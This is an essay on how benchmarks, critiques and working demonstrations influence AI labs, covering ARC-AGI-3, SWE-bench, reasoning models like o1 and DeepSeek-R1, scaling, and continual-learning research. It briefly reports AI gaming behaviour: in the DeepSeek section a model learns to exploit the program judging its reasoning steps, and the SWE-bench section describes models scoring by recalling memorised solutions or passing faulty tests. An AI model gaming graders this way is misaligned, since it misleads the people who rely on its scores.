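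Bigio and Sanders found that the harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had Sol summarise old material instead of losing it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced a sixth as much output. They estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

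This is the clearest documented case in ARC's history of developers acting on outside work, because staff at a frontier laboratory name the work that prompted theirs. But they only turned on two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products, and did not change the model. Much of Sol's trouble was that it could not keep its earlier reasoning, though a critic who saw the 7.8 per cent result could reasonably have concluded that it was unable to learn from experience.

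The laboratory influenced the benchmark in turn. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that settings available to every customer were fair, provided nobody had developed them for ARC. By September the foundation was reporting two scores, one using its Standard harness and one using a Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, so that every company's model faces the same conditions. The Provider Adapter also preserves hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features designed by the model's maker. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none.

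Managers and investors may see only one of the two numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the models used different harnesses. TNW admits making the same comparison.

A low score also doesn't show which ability is missing. At launch, a research team gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness built by hand for one game. It scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one, which suggests that it could see the screen well enough but did not know what to do. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes the difficulty to perception rather than planning. Both explanations may be right, since that paper concerns contest programs that have to run on a single graphics processor. It also points out that the squared penalty lowers the score for every exploratory move,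 so a program does better to analyse the picture and plan before acting. The scoring may therefore discourage the exploration that the test was meant to reward.

The foundation had expected that models, even after they learned to finish the games, would need far more moves than people. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

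### Whether ARC changed what laboratories did

The benchmark certainly changed what laboratories measured and advertised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement puts the 99.9 per cent near the top. The benchmark probably also changed some training slightly, as the 300 puzzles suggest. But no laboratory has said that it moved a research team onto exploration or adaptation because of ARC. Laboratories rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders can't tell whether any bought practice games resembling ARC-AGI-3.

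Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gives some reason to think that ARC measured progress it did not cause. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points more per year. Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. General ability therefore grew at close to its usual rate while the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from almost zero to 62.7 per cent.

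A leap on one test can come from steady improvement. Suppose that each month of general progress triples a model's odds of success on a task. If it starts at 0.5 per cent, it reaches only 1.5 per cent after one month and about 4 per cent after two, but 29 per cent after four and 55 per cent after five. The actual scores from March to September followed roughly this path. They are not simple success rates, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a steep curve alone is not evidence of a special effort.

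However, the index is weak evidence about reallocation. If a laboratory moved 2 per cent of its researchers from office software to puzzle games, the index would hardly change, because it averages many tests. It does count against the stronger claim that ARC made the frontier as a whole advance faster. Researchers could test for reallocation by keeping sealed a second set of tasks that test the same ability in a quite different format, and running each new model on both sets. If laboratories trained towards the public test, scores on it should rise faster than scores on the sealed set. ARC's hidden games don't work for this because they share the format of the public ones.

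The prize drew in people outside the frontier laboratories. The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams and 90 papers, compared with 47 papers the year before. Faisal reports 708 papers in 2026 and 8,466 teams across two contests, though some teams may have entered both. Some of these people agreed with Chollet's diagnosis before they worked on the benchmark. Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher in Bangalore, explains in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that he already thought the most important problem in AI was how to learn from few examples. He chose ARC because it has only about a thousand puzzles and researchers with little money can afford it. He trained a small model from scratch for 67 cents, and it scored 44 per cent on the original puzzles.

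There is no evidence yet that the methods these contestants published sped up the development of frontier models. The foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses to be built into models eventually, as chain-of-thought prompting was. If that happens, the prize will have helped builders more by paying for methods than by publicising the weakness.

### SWE-bench, where customers wanted the same thing

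SWE-bench was more directly connected to training. In October 2023 Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, collected 2,294 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and has to write a fix, which is then checked with automatic tests. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent. In August 2024 OpenAI had programmers check the tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By the end of 2025 the leading models were solving about 80 per cent of those.

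The format combines a project, a report and a set of automatic tests, which is what a laboratory needs to train a model by trial and reward. An engineer who had read only that language models were bad at programming would have had to invent it. In 2025 Yang and others built SWE-smith, which made 50,000 tasks in this format from 128 projects, and used it to train an open model that solved 40 per cent of SWE-bench Verified.

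But SWE-bench is weak evidence of how far a benchmark can redirect builders, because customers were already willing to pay for programming. The laboratories would have worked on it without a benchmark, and they bought coding environments of their own. ARC's puzzles had no customers, so the score's own influence is easier to see there, and it appears much smaller.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that wrote good code could therefore get stuck at a score in the eighties, while one that remembered the expected solutions could score higher. By then, a laboratory that pursued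 the last few points would have been training its model to satisfy faulty tests.

### When the score improves and little else does

Sutskever suspects that something similar happens more widely. He told Patel that the teams producing training environments have great freedom in what they build. Researchers want a model to look good on evaluations when they release it, so they ask what training would help with those tasks. He thought this was often unintentional. If models also generalise poorly, this could explain why they do so well on hard tests but make elementary mistakes in real work.

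Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best with a student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first student, only more so, because laboratories collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

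Patel remarked that researchers who fixate on evaluations are doing "the real reward hacking", a term usually used for models that satisfy the grader without doing the work. He suggested that a laboratory could either add environments for whatever the tests leave out, such as good judgement about how to improve a large program, or look for a way of learning in which practice at one thing improves performance at others. Sutskever's account implies that benchmarks push laboratories towards the first option, because each new environment raises a score, while the second may show no result for years.

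Sutskever offered this only as a possible explanation, and his own company is betting on a different approach. But if he is right, benchmarks strongly affect what builders do and have less effect on how fast they reach AGI. They might even slow progress towards AGI by occupying people who would otherwise work on generalisation. A critic who hoped for delay could not rely on this, because Amodei may be right that enough varied environments also produce general ability.

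In *The Second Half*, an essay published in April 2025 while he was working at OpenAI, SWE-bench co-creator Shunyu Yao argued instead that researchers should put more effort into deciding what to measure than into new methods. He thought the field had found a general recipe: train on a vast amount of text, scale up, and let the model reason before it acts. A clever method for one task might improve the result by 5 per cent, he wrote, while the next general model would improve it by 30 without being designed for that task.

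Yao gave long-term memory as an example. Benchmarks usually set tasks one at a time and average the scores. A software engineer at Google gets better at her job as she comes to know the code, but an agent on SWE-bench gains nothing from having solved the previous problem. Yao wrote that researchers had proposed methods for long-term memory but lacked suitable benchmarks to show their value. This is a builder's claim that a known weakness was neglected because there was no good test for it. On that view, the critic with 500 office tasks would speed up the work more than critics who only write that models need memory.

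Yao's own figures weaken the claim, though. If the next general model gains 30 per cent on a task without anyone aiming at it, the benchmark for that task did not cause the gain. His argument works only for abilities that the general recipe will not produce until somebody sets up the right kind of task, and his leading candidate is memory. Laboratories can also write such tests privately, so an outsider's benchmark saves them only the time it takes to write one. But public benchmarks also serve officials and safety researchers, who have no access to the private ones and would otherwise have to rely on what the companies say their models can do.

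## Working demonstrations compared with diagnoses

After a benchmark shows that models lack an ability, a demonstration shows that somebody has built it. Reasoning models allow a comparison of the two, because researchers had publicly described the missing ability for years before OpenAI showed a model that had it. OpenAI kept most of its method secret, so competitors saw that the general approach worked without learning exactly how.

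### Five years of calls for slower thought

Psychologists sometimes divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Most adults use System 1 to answer 2 + 2 and System 2 to answer 17 × 24. In a December 2019 lecture at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Yoshua Bengio argued that deep learning had become good at System 1 tasks and now had to master System 2. He suggested building networks from separate modules that would attend to a few high-level concepts at a time and learn how causes lead to effects.

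Builders came to describe the weakness in the same terms. Karpathy, then back at OpenAI, said in a November 2023 lecture that language models had only a System 1. He said many people wanted models that could think about a question for half an hour. Earlier that year, Hassabis had told *Wired* that Google's Gemini would combine language models with techniques from AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players partly by searching through possible moves.

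Partial remedies were also public, including chain-of-thought prompting and STaR, a 2022 method that trained a model on its own written solutions whenever they reached the right answer. By 2024 anyone could read about the missing ability, several possible mechanisms and some early methods. But no one had published a model showing that any of these methods would keep improving with more computing power.

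### What OpenAI revealed

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, where its earlier GPT-4o model had solved 12 per cent. OpenAI did not publish the training data, the details of the reward or the size of the model, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

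In its announcement, OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and published curves showing that accuracy rose steadily with more training and more time spent on each answer. It also printed a few complete examples of the reasoning, in which o1 tried one approach, found a mistake and started again. Competitors therefore got a short hint about the method along with the demonstration, so nobody can say how much the scores alone would have helped them. But the hint was close to what researchers had already published, and the new part was the evidence that it was right.

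OpenAI's o1 came almost five years after Bengio's lecture, but other companies followed it within months. According to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi hard against the full-blooded version o1 of multimodal* (2025), Moonshot AI released a mathematics model called k0-math in November 2024, k1 in December and Kimi k1.5 in January 2025. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November and released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January, 130 days after o1. Google and Alibaba also released reasoning models before the end of 2024.

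That comparison exaggerates the effect of a demonstration, because the companies that followed o1 had much better language models than anyone had in 2019, and some were already working on reasoning.

### What DeepSeek had and what it had to find

DeepSeek had published its main training algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1. The model attempts the same question several times, and a program gives each answer a reward, r. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

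A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a question are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

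The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. A language model from 2019 would almost never have solved a contest problem, so a builder who acted on Bengio's diagnosis right away would probably have failed even with the right recipe, as Karpathy did with his early computer-using agent.

DeepSeek's first results with GRPO were also ambiguous. Reinforcement learning made its mathematics model more accurate but no more likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. The researchers concluded that training had made the model more consistent without improving its fundamental abilities. A laboratory could reasonably have taken this as a reason not to spend much more on the method.

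*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek applied the algorithm to a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek rewarded only a correct final answer and a required format, and gave the model no human examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. After further training, the released model scored 79.8 per cent, compared with 79.2 for o1.

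DeepSeek tried several recipes, including this simple one. Its first experiments used two smaller models, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Only the larger models, starting at 32 billion weights, made substantial gains. Someone who had tested the idea only on the smaller models would have wrongly concluded that it didn't work.

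Seeing o1 did not tell DeepSeek which method to use, so it also tried rewarding each reasoning step as well as the final answer. OpenAI had published encouraging results with step-by-step feedback in 2023, which made this an obvious guess about how o1 worked. But Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the program that judged the steps. They then tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and they could not train a reliable enough judge to guide the search.

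Once DeepSeek had found a training method that worked, using it was cheap. The company later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, not counting the base model or the failed experiments. For a company that already had a strong base model, compute for the final run was not the main obstacle.

### Whether o1 prompted the work

The first version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper credited OpenAI with being the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought, and said no published method had matched o1. This shows that DeepSeek measured its success against o1, but not that it would have done something different without o1.

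The later version by Guo and colleagues contains a hint that DeepSeek may have done some of the work before o1 came out. It mentions experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba released in August 2024, but the phrase "prior to the launch" of o1 could refer either to the experiments or only to the model's release. The experiments were meant to rule out copying, since a model released in August could not have trained on o1's answers. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version.

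It is still unclear whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models in training DeepSeek-V3-Base. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the training text included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but say they did not add such answers deliberately. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output.

Being able to query a working model can help a competitor far more than reading about the method behind it. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with its own reinforcement learning recipe, and that model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, it scored 72.6 per cent. The benefit to competitors is probably why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning.

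### Kimi and the work of making it run

Moonshot had a different starting point, a well-known chatbot that could read very long documents. A reasoning model also has to handle very long texts, which it writes itself. Moonshot's paper, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), describes earlier published attempts to train language models with reinforcement learning as uncompetitive, and cites OpenAI's work on training the chain of thought.

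Much of what Moonshot developed was engineering. One very long answer can hold up a whole round of training and leave thousands of chips idle. Moonshot's system stops such an answer partway and continues it in a later round, which helped the company train on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Moonshot also penalised needlessly long answers and removed questions that a model could answer correctly by guessing.

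*Kimi k1.5* reports 77.5 per cent on AIME, without tree search or rewards for separate steps. So two companies arrived at similar, simple recipes within about four months of o1, although OpenAI had not disclosed its own. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, treated the direction as settled. He told KrASIA that reinforcement learning was "highly deterministic" as a method, and that the main issue was how to tune the model properly. He was promoting his company's products, but his description fits what Moonshot built.

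### Why a working system is more persuasive

A diagnosis may raise a laboratory's confidence in a direction, but a rival's success nearly settles whether that direction can work. The difference grows when early experiments fail. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would be worth $500 million if it succeeded, so it is worth pursuing only if its chance of success exceeds 20 per cent. Suppose also that a wrong idea always fails, and that each experiment has an even chance of missing a correct idea because of a bug or a model that is too small. The starting figures in this table are invented.

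| What the laboratory has seen | Belief at the start (%) | After one failure (%) | After three failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| A persuasive essay | 25 | 14 | 4 |
| A rival's working system | 95 | 90 | 70 |

With neither the essay nor the demonstration, the laboratory never starts. With the essay, it starts but gives up after one failure. With the demonstration, it keeps going after three failures, long enough to try a larger model or a different reward. o1 may have had this effect on DeepSeek, whose small models failed first, but no published account dates those failures or explains why the team persisted.

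The table treats each direction as one idea, but a real direction contains many recipes. A laboratory may be 95 per cent sure that reasoning can work but only 10 per cent sure that tree search will. The demonstration gives it a reason to try the next recipe when the first fails. In Gao's terms, the demonstration supplies part of the scarce knowledge of which ideas are correct.

A rival's product also puts pressure on a chief executive to respond, which an essay about System 2 does not. Customers can compare the product with what they already have, and investors will ask what the company plans to do. Some of the rush after o1 could therefore have come from competition rather than from a change of belief.

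### Scaling before and after GPT-3

Advocates of scaling argued that neural networks lacked size, data and computing power more than they lacked a new design. Unlike most diagnoses, theirs included a method for fixing the problem, and evidence for it was published early. Researchers at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported in 2017 that errors fell predictably as training data grew. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar pattern in language models. With enough data, a model with ten times as many weights had a loss, a measure of prediction error, about 16 per cent lower.

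Unlike the curves, GPT-3 showed what a model with a lower loss could do. The model, which OpenAI described in May 2020, could perform new tasks, such as translating or answering questions, after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Several organisations then built models of similar or greater size, including DeepMind's Gopher, Meta's OPT and, in April 2022, Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

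One participant in an online discussion among alignment researchers thought the "media firestorm" around GPT-3 had probably made it much easier to get money and support for PaLM inside Google. On this view, publicity does its own harm because it reaches executives who would never read a technical paper. Another participant found this plausible, and added that an early insight such as the scaling hypothesis in 2018 would have brought AGI considerably closer if everyone had adopted it. They thought it might have done nearly as much harm if only the companies explicitly pursuing AGI had adopted it.

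David Luan was better placed to see the obstacle at Google, because he had worked at OpenAI before spending a year in charge of Google's language model effort. He explains in the podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that Google's researchers each received credits for time on chips, so anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. While at OpenAI, Luan had expected a Google researcher with a similar design to build such a model first. He thinks OpenAI won because "we took big swings and we focused".

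Google's researchers had the idea and the company had the chips, but the researchers could not bring enough of them together for one project. Another essay in favour of scaling would have added little. A competitor's famous success might well have persuaded managers to override the credit system, and the argument about PaLM depends on this. Luan's account makes it more believable but doesn't confirm it, and there seems to be no public first-hand account from PaLM's developers that does. The PaLM paper credits GPT-3 with a scientific result and does not discuss Google's budget. Google was also already building larger models. It published T5, with 11 billion weights, in 2019, and a translation model with 600 billion weights a month after GPT-3.

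### How the first team chose its direction

Working demonstrations cannot be the only thing that persuades builders, because someone has to build the first one. OpenAI started work on o1 before anyone else had demonstrated a model like it, so something weaker than a demonstration must have been enough.

In 2021 OpenAI researchers demonstrated that a model did better at school mathematics when it wrote many solutions to each problem and a second model, trained for the task, picked the best. This improved accuracy about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. Noam Brown had found something similar in poker. He has said that letting his program think for 20 seconds about a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times bigger and training it for 100,000 times longer. When he joined OpenAI in 2023, he announced that he would try to make such methods general.

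Hunter Lightman, who worked on mathematical reasoning at OpenAI, told TechCrunch in 2025 that research there works from the bottom up, and that the company backed o1 once researchers showed it the evidence. Even inside the lab, a working result seems to have led to the large investment. Scaling had developed in the same way, with GPT-1's results justifying GPT-2, and GPT-2's results and the published scaling curves justifying GPT-3.

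On these accounts, a diagnosis could still help at the beginning, when a few researchers are deciding what to try with a small budget. They don't need to be 95 per cent sure, because a first experiment may take only a few weeks. If public discussion of System 2 persuaded one person to work on reasoning instead of image generation, it could have mattered long before any executive noticed. None of the OpenAI researchers mentioned here has credited Bengio's lecture or any similar criticism. They say they were motivated by models' poor performance at mathematics, which anyone could see, and by the fact that extra thinking had already worked in games.

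Brown's announcement is also evidence about how readily other labs act on such statements. Rivals could read it 14 months before o1, and Brown had an outstanding record and results to support him. Hassabis had described a related plan a few weeks earlier. Google still released its first reasoning model three months after OpenAI, a delay that is hard to attribute to Google not knowing what to try.

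### How much a pointer to the next paradigm could save

People who think language models will never become AGI usually expect the next big idea to take a long time. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He lists the main steps towards today's models, including the first neural networks in the 1950s, deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning in 2024. He then asks where the path to AGI would branch off. He expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning, and argues that even LeCun would place the branch no further back than the transformer.

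To estimate when the next such step will come, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In a common version of the rule, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25 per cent. Deep learning was 16 years old, so the chance of an advance that large reaches 25 per cent after a little over five years. These estimates are very rough, since they use only the age of the last advance. The same method gives an even chance that the next advance as large as the transformer will take more than nine years. If builders would otherwise spend those years without the right idea, a correct pointer could save them a lot of time.

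Alexander's other argument suggests that much less time would be saved. He thinks labs already have many proposals "lying around" and will not risk pursuing them while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals. In the earlier example, with 40 directions and enough chips to test ten at a time, a correct shortlist cut the search from 2.5 rounds to one. If the search took five months without the shortlist, the shortlist would save three months. A shortlist published before scaling stalled would save no time until then.

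The search for the next idea could also affect the pace of AI progress more than earlier searches did. Astral Codex Ten points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and attributes most of that time to scaling up. Laboratories now have the chips, so they might be able to use the right idea at full scale soon after finding it. The search would then be the main limit on progress, and shortening it by three months would bring AGI nearly three months closer.

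Reasoning models partly fit this account. The proposals already existed, and once competitors knew to look, they found a version that worked within months. But OpenAI started before scaling had stalled, so at least one laboratory was willing to pursue a new direction while the old one was still producing gains. A laboratory might therefore use a pointer earlier than Alexander expects, unless it has already started work in that direction, as OpenAI had.

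## Continual learning, 2025 to 2026

Ruthenis feared that if AI researchers on Twitter settled on one weakness, the laboratories would give it more attention. Continual learning was one of his examples, and in June 2025 a popular essay made it a common topic. The papers, interviews and company launches about continual learning have dates, so we can compare what builders did before and after the essay.

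### Why a released model stops learning

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, and then on sums involving two. As it learned the second set, it forgot how to do the first. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that it still affects language models, perhaps the larger ones most.

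Training a model on a new question can spoil its answer to an old one, even when the model has only two weights. Suppose the model's answer is w₁ × a + w₂ × b, where a and b describe the question. For the first question, a and b are both 1 and the right answer is 2, which the model gives when both weights are 1. For the second question, a is 1, b is 0, and the right answer is 3. Training on the second question alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because b is 0. The model now answers the second question correctly but gives 4 for the first.

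The model could fit both answers, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 give the correct answer to each question. Training on the two questions together would have found those weights, which is why developers who update a language model mix some of the old text in with the new.

Once a company releases a model, it normally stops changing the weights. One reason is that further training can make the model forget what it learned earlier. Another is that a model that learned from every conversation would also learn from people who wanted to make it racist. When a chatbot remembers a user's name, a separate program has usually saved a note and added it to the text the model reads.

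Companies have other ways around the problem. They can add a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, a method called LoRA, which the news site compares to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. This works for small changes but not for turning the model to an entirely different subject. Companies can also let the model search a database, or give it a longer context window, which is the amount of text it can consider at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens.

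### Titans

On 31 December 2024, five months before the essay, three Google researchers posted *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), a design for a model that changes some of its weights while it reads. They compared a transformer's attention to short-term memory, because attention is accurate but covers only the current context, and added a small network as long-term memory.

For each token, the model produces a key, k, and a value, v, which work roughly like a label and the contents of a box. The memory, M, tries to produce the value from the key, and its error is

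loss = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this loss tells the model how to change the memory's weights to reduce the error. Behrouz and colleagues call it surprise, since it is large when the text differs from what the memory would have predicted. The update has two steps:

S = η × (previous S) − θ × gradient

new M = (1 − α) × (old M) + S

Here θ sets how strongly the memory responds to the latest surprise, η sets how much earlier surprise carries over, and α sets how much old material is erased. The model learns during ordinary training to adjust all three as it processes its input.

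Suppose the memory M is a single number that starts at 0, and the text keeps repeating a pair with key 1 and value 1. The gradient is 2(M − 1), which is −2 at the start. If θ is 0.25 and the other two settings are 0, M rises to 0.5 after the first repetition, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. Each repetition is less surprising than the one before and changes the memory less.

The largest of these models had 760 million weights. Behrouz and colleagues reported that Titans beat transformers with the same context window and could handle texts of more than two million tokens. But most of the model stays fixed, and *ATLAS* (2025), from the same line of work at Google, acknowledges that typically no lasting skill carries over once the memory is cleared. A chatbot built this way could follow a very long conversation and still repeat its mistakes in the next one.

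Other researchers also had trouble using the method. *Titans Revisited* (2025) describes an attempt to rebuild the design without the code, which Google had not published with the original paper. That paper gave equations but left several design choices unclear, so the team had to test the alternatives.

### Patel's essay

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, Karpathy and Amodei, published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* on 2 June 2025. He said he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, on jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs. It bothered him more that they did not improve. If he rewrote a model's first few paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions, but it had lost all of this by the next session.

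He compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving written instructions to the next one. He argued that no child would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. Human employees are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures.

The essay describes a symptom and names a missing ability, but proposes no remedy. Patel considered one possible method, having a model turn a user's feedback into practice exercises for itself, and thought it sounded really hard. He saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into existing models. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

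He was much more definite about its value, arguing that copies of one model could work in every kind of job and pool what they learned, so the model might become superintelligent without further algorithmic improvements. The essay gave builders a strong argument for trying, but little guidance on how to proceed.

The essay has 1,454 likes on Patel's list of his top posts, about four times as many as his interviews with Karpathy and Sutskever, though many people watch the interviews elsewhere.

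### What the replies added

One of two well-informed replies below the essay on Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He pointed out that *AI 2027*, the scenario he and others had published that April, already included continual learning. In it, a company retrains its model every week, and later every day, partly on data from the model's real work. This is closer to a method than anything in Patel's essay, and it had already been public for two months.

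Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, broke the weakness into two parts: models are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well, and they learn less from each example. He thought both were differences of degree and were shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, he expected simple further training to be enough, but nobody was offering it as an easy feature.

He also doubted that continual learning was the main constraint. He wrote that models usually failed at programming because they were confused or bad at working independently, and that builders had easier improvements to make elsewhere. If he was right, Patel's diagnosis was true, but the laboratories were right to work on other problems first.

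Greenblatt's comment gave builders more information than the essay did. A popular diagnosis attracts replies from people who know the subject better, and they often supply details its author left out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed this in his own reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He suggested several fixes for the problems Patel raised, but when he got to computer use, he declined to "keep working for the big labs for free" by giving more details.

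Mowshowitz also disputed what Patel concluded from reasoning models. Patel had noted that o1 came two years after GPT-4, although the method now looks simple. Mowshowitz thought that most of this time was spent having the idea and committing to it, and that implementing it took about four months once people knew it worked. By his account, pointing out what is missing could save a lot of time, but only if it persuaded the laboratory to commit.

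### Whether anything is missing

Some people think laboratories will never need to solve the problem Patel described. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle too attractive for researchers to leave alone. According to the news site Transformer, he expects larger systems to end up doing something indistinguishable from human learning, without needing a special method.

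Mowshowitz argued that Patel's saxophone students were much worse off than a language model. A model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, look up millions more, write itself new tools and restart from the same state as often as necessary. Patel could show it a set of edited examples at the start of each session. Mowshowitz thought today's models would transform the economy even if continual learning never arrived, as people learned to work around their limits.

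Patel had already answered part of this. Programs such as Claude Code summarise a long session so that the model can continue, and he had seen one undo a carefully worked-out improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested putting the reason in a code comment. That should help when the lesson can be put into words, but an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy is much harder to write down.

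Models have also become better at using notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a test in which Claude ignored an irrelevant note at the start of its context, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it. The piece predicts that memory and long context will provide a quite useful form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027.

If Lambert is right, the essay was correct about what models could not do but misleading about what builders should change.

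### Nested Learning

Google announced its next design on 7 November 2025. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but cannot form new long-term memories. A transformer has two kinds of memory: attention, which takes in every new token, and the weights that store its general knowledge, which never change after training.

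Behrouz and colleagues filled the gap with a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. To illustrate, one block might change every hundred tokens, another every ten thousand and a third every million. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they stored, while the slow ones keep it longer. When a fast block loses something, the model may be able to recover part of it from a slower one.

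The test model, Hope, combines this chain with a version of Titans that also learns how to change its own updates. A builder can start the chain from the weights of an existing transformer instead of repeating pre-training. On three text datasets to which new categories were added over time, the Hope version classified more accurately than the other methods tested, including one that put the examples into the context.

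In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) wrote that nested learning could "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The longer paper is more cautious and describes forgetting as a natural result of compressing information into limited space.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the news site Transformer that the idea was not new and that Google's researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He thought a system that learned the way people do would have to find its own training data in new experiences, work out what problem it faced and learn from it without forgetting what it already knew. Nested Learning still depends on people to prepare the data.

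The published tests support Liu on this point, because they measured how well Hope retained material, not whether it could learn a new skill at work. The models were also small. Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher, noted that they had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Gemini 3 Pro. When an investor asked Behrouz how far the work went towards continual learning, he said it might conceivably be enough, "but I doubt that".

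Sutton disagrees with Liu about how hard forgetting is to fix. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a method that keeps resetting little-used parts of a network. He and his colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2024, mainly as a remedy for networks that gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton, a famous critic of language models, had therefore offered builders a method, with experiments, a year before Patel's essay, but no frontier laboratory has announced a model that uses it.

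### Predictions for 2026

In August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Karpathy thought the field was three to five big papers away from a solution. In November Sutskever told Patel he agreed that the gap was important.

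Patel expected slower progress. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called continual learning his "hobby horse" and predicted that laboratories would release something under that name in 2026, but he thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He wrote that once one laboratory had a partial success, people would work out the method by using the product and other laboratories would soon copy it, as happened after o1.

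Google's researchers came closest to such a release. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) still described continual learning as something existing models lacked. Their method gives a model time offline to store what it picked up during use. Google presented it to a wider audience on 27 October 2026, and Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains how it works.

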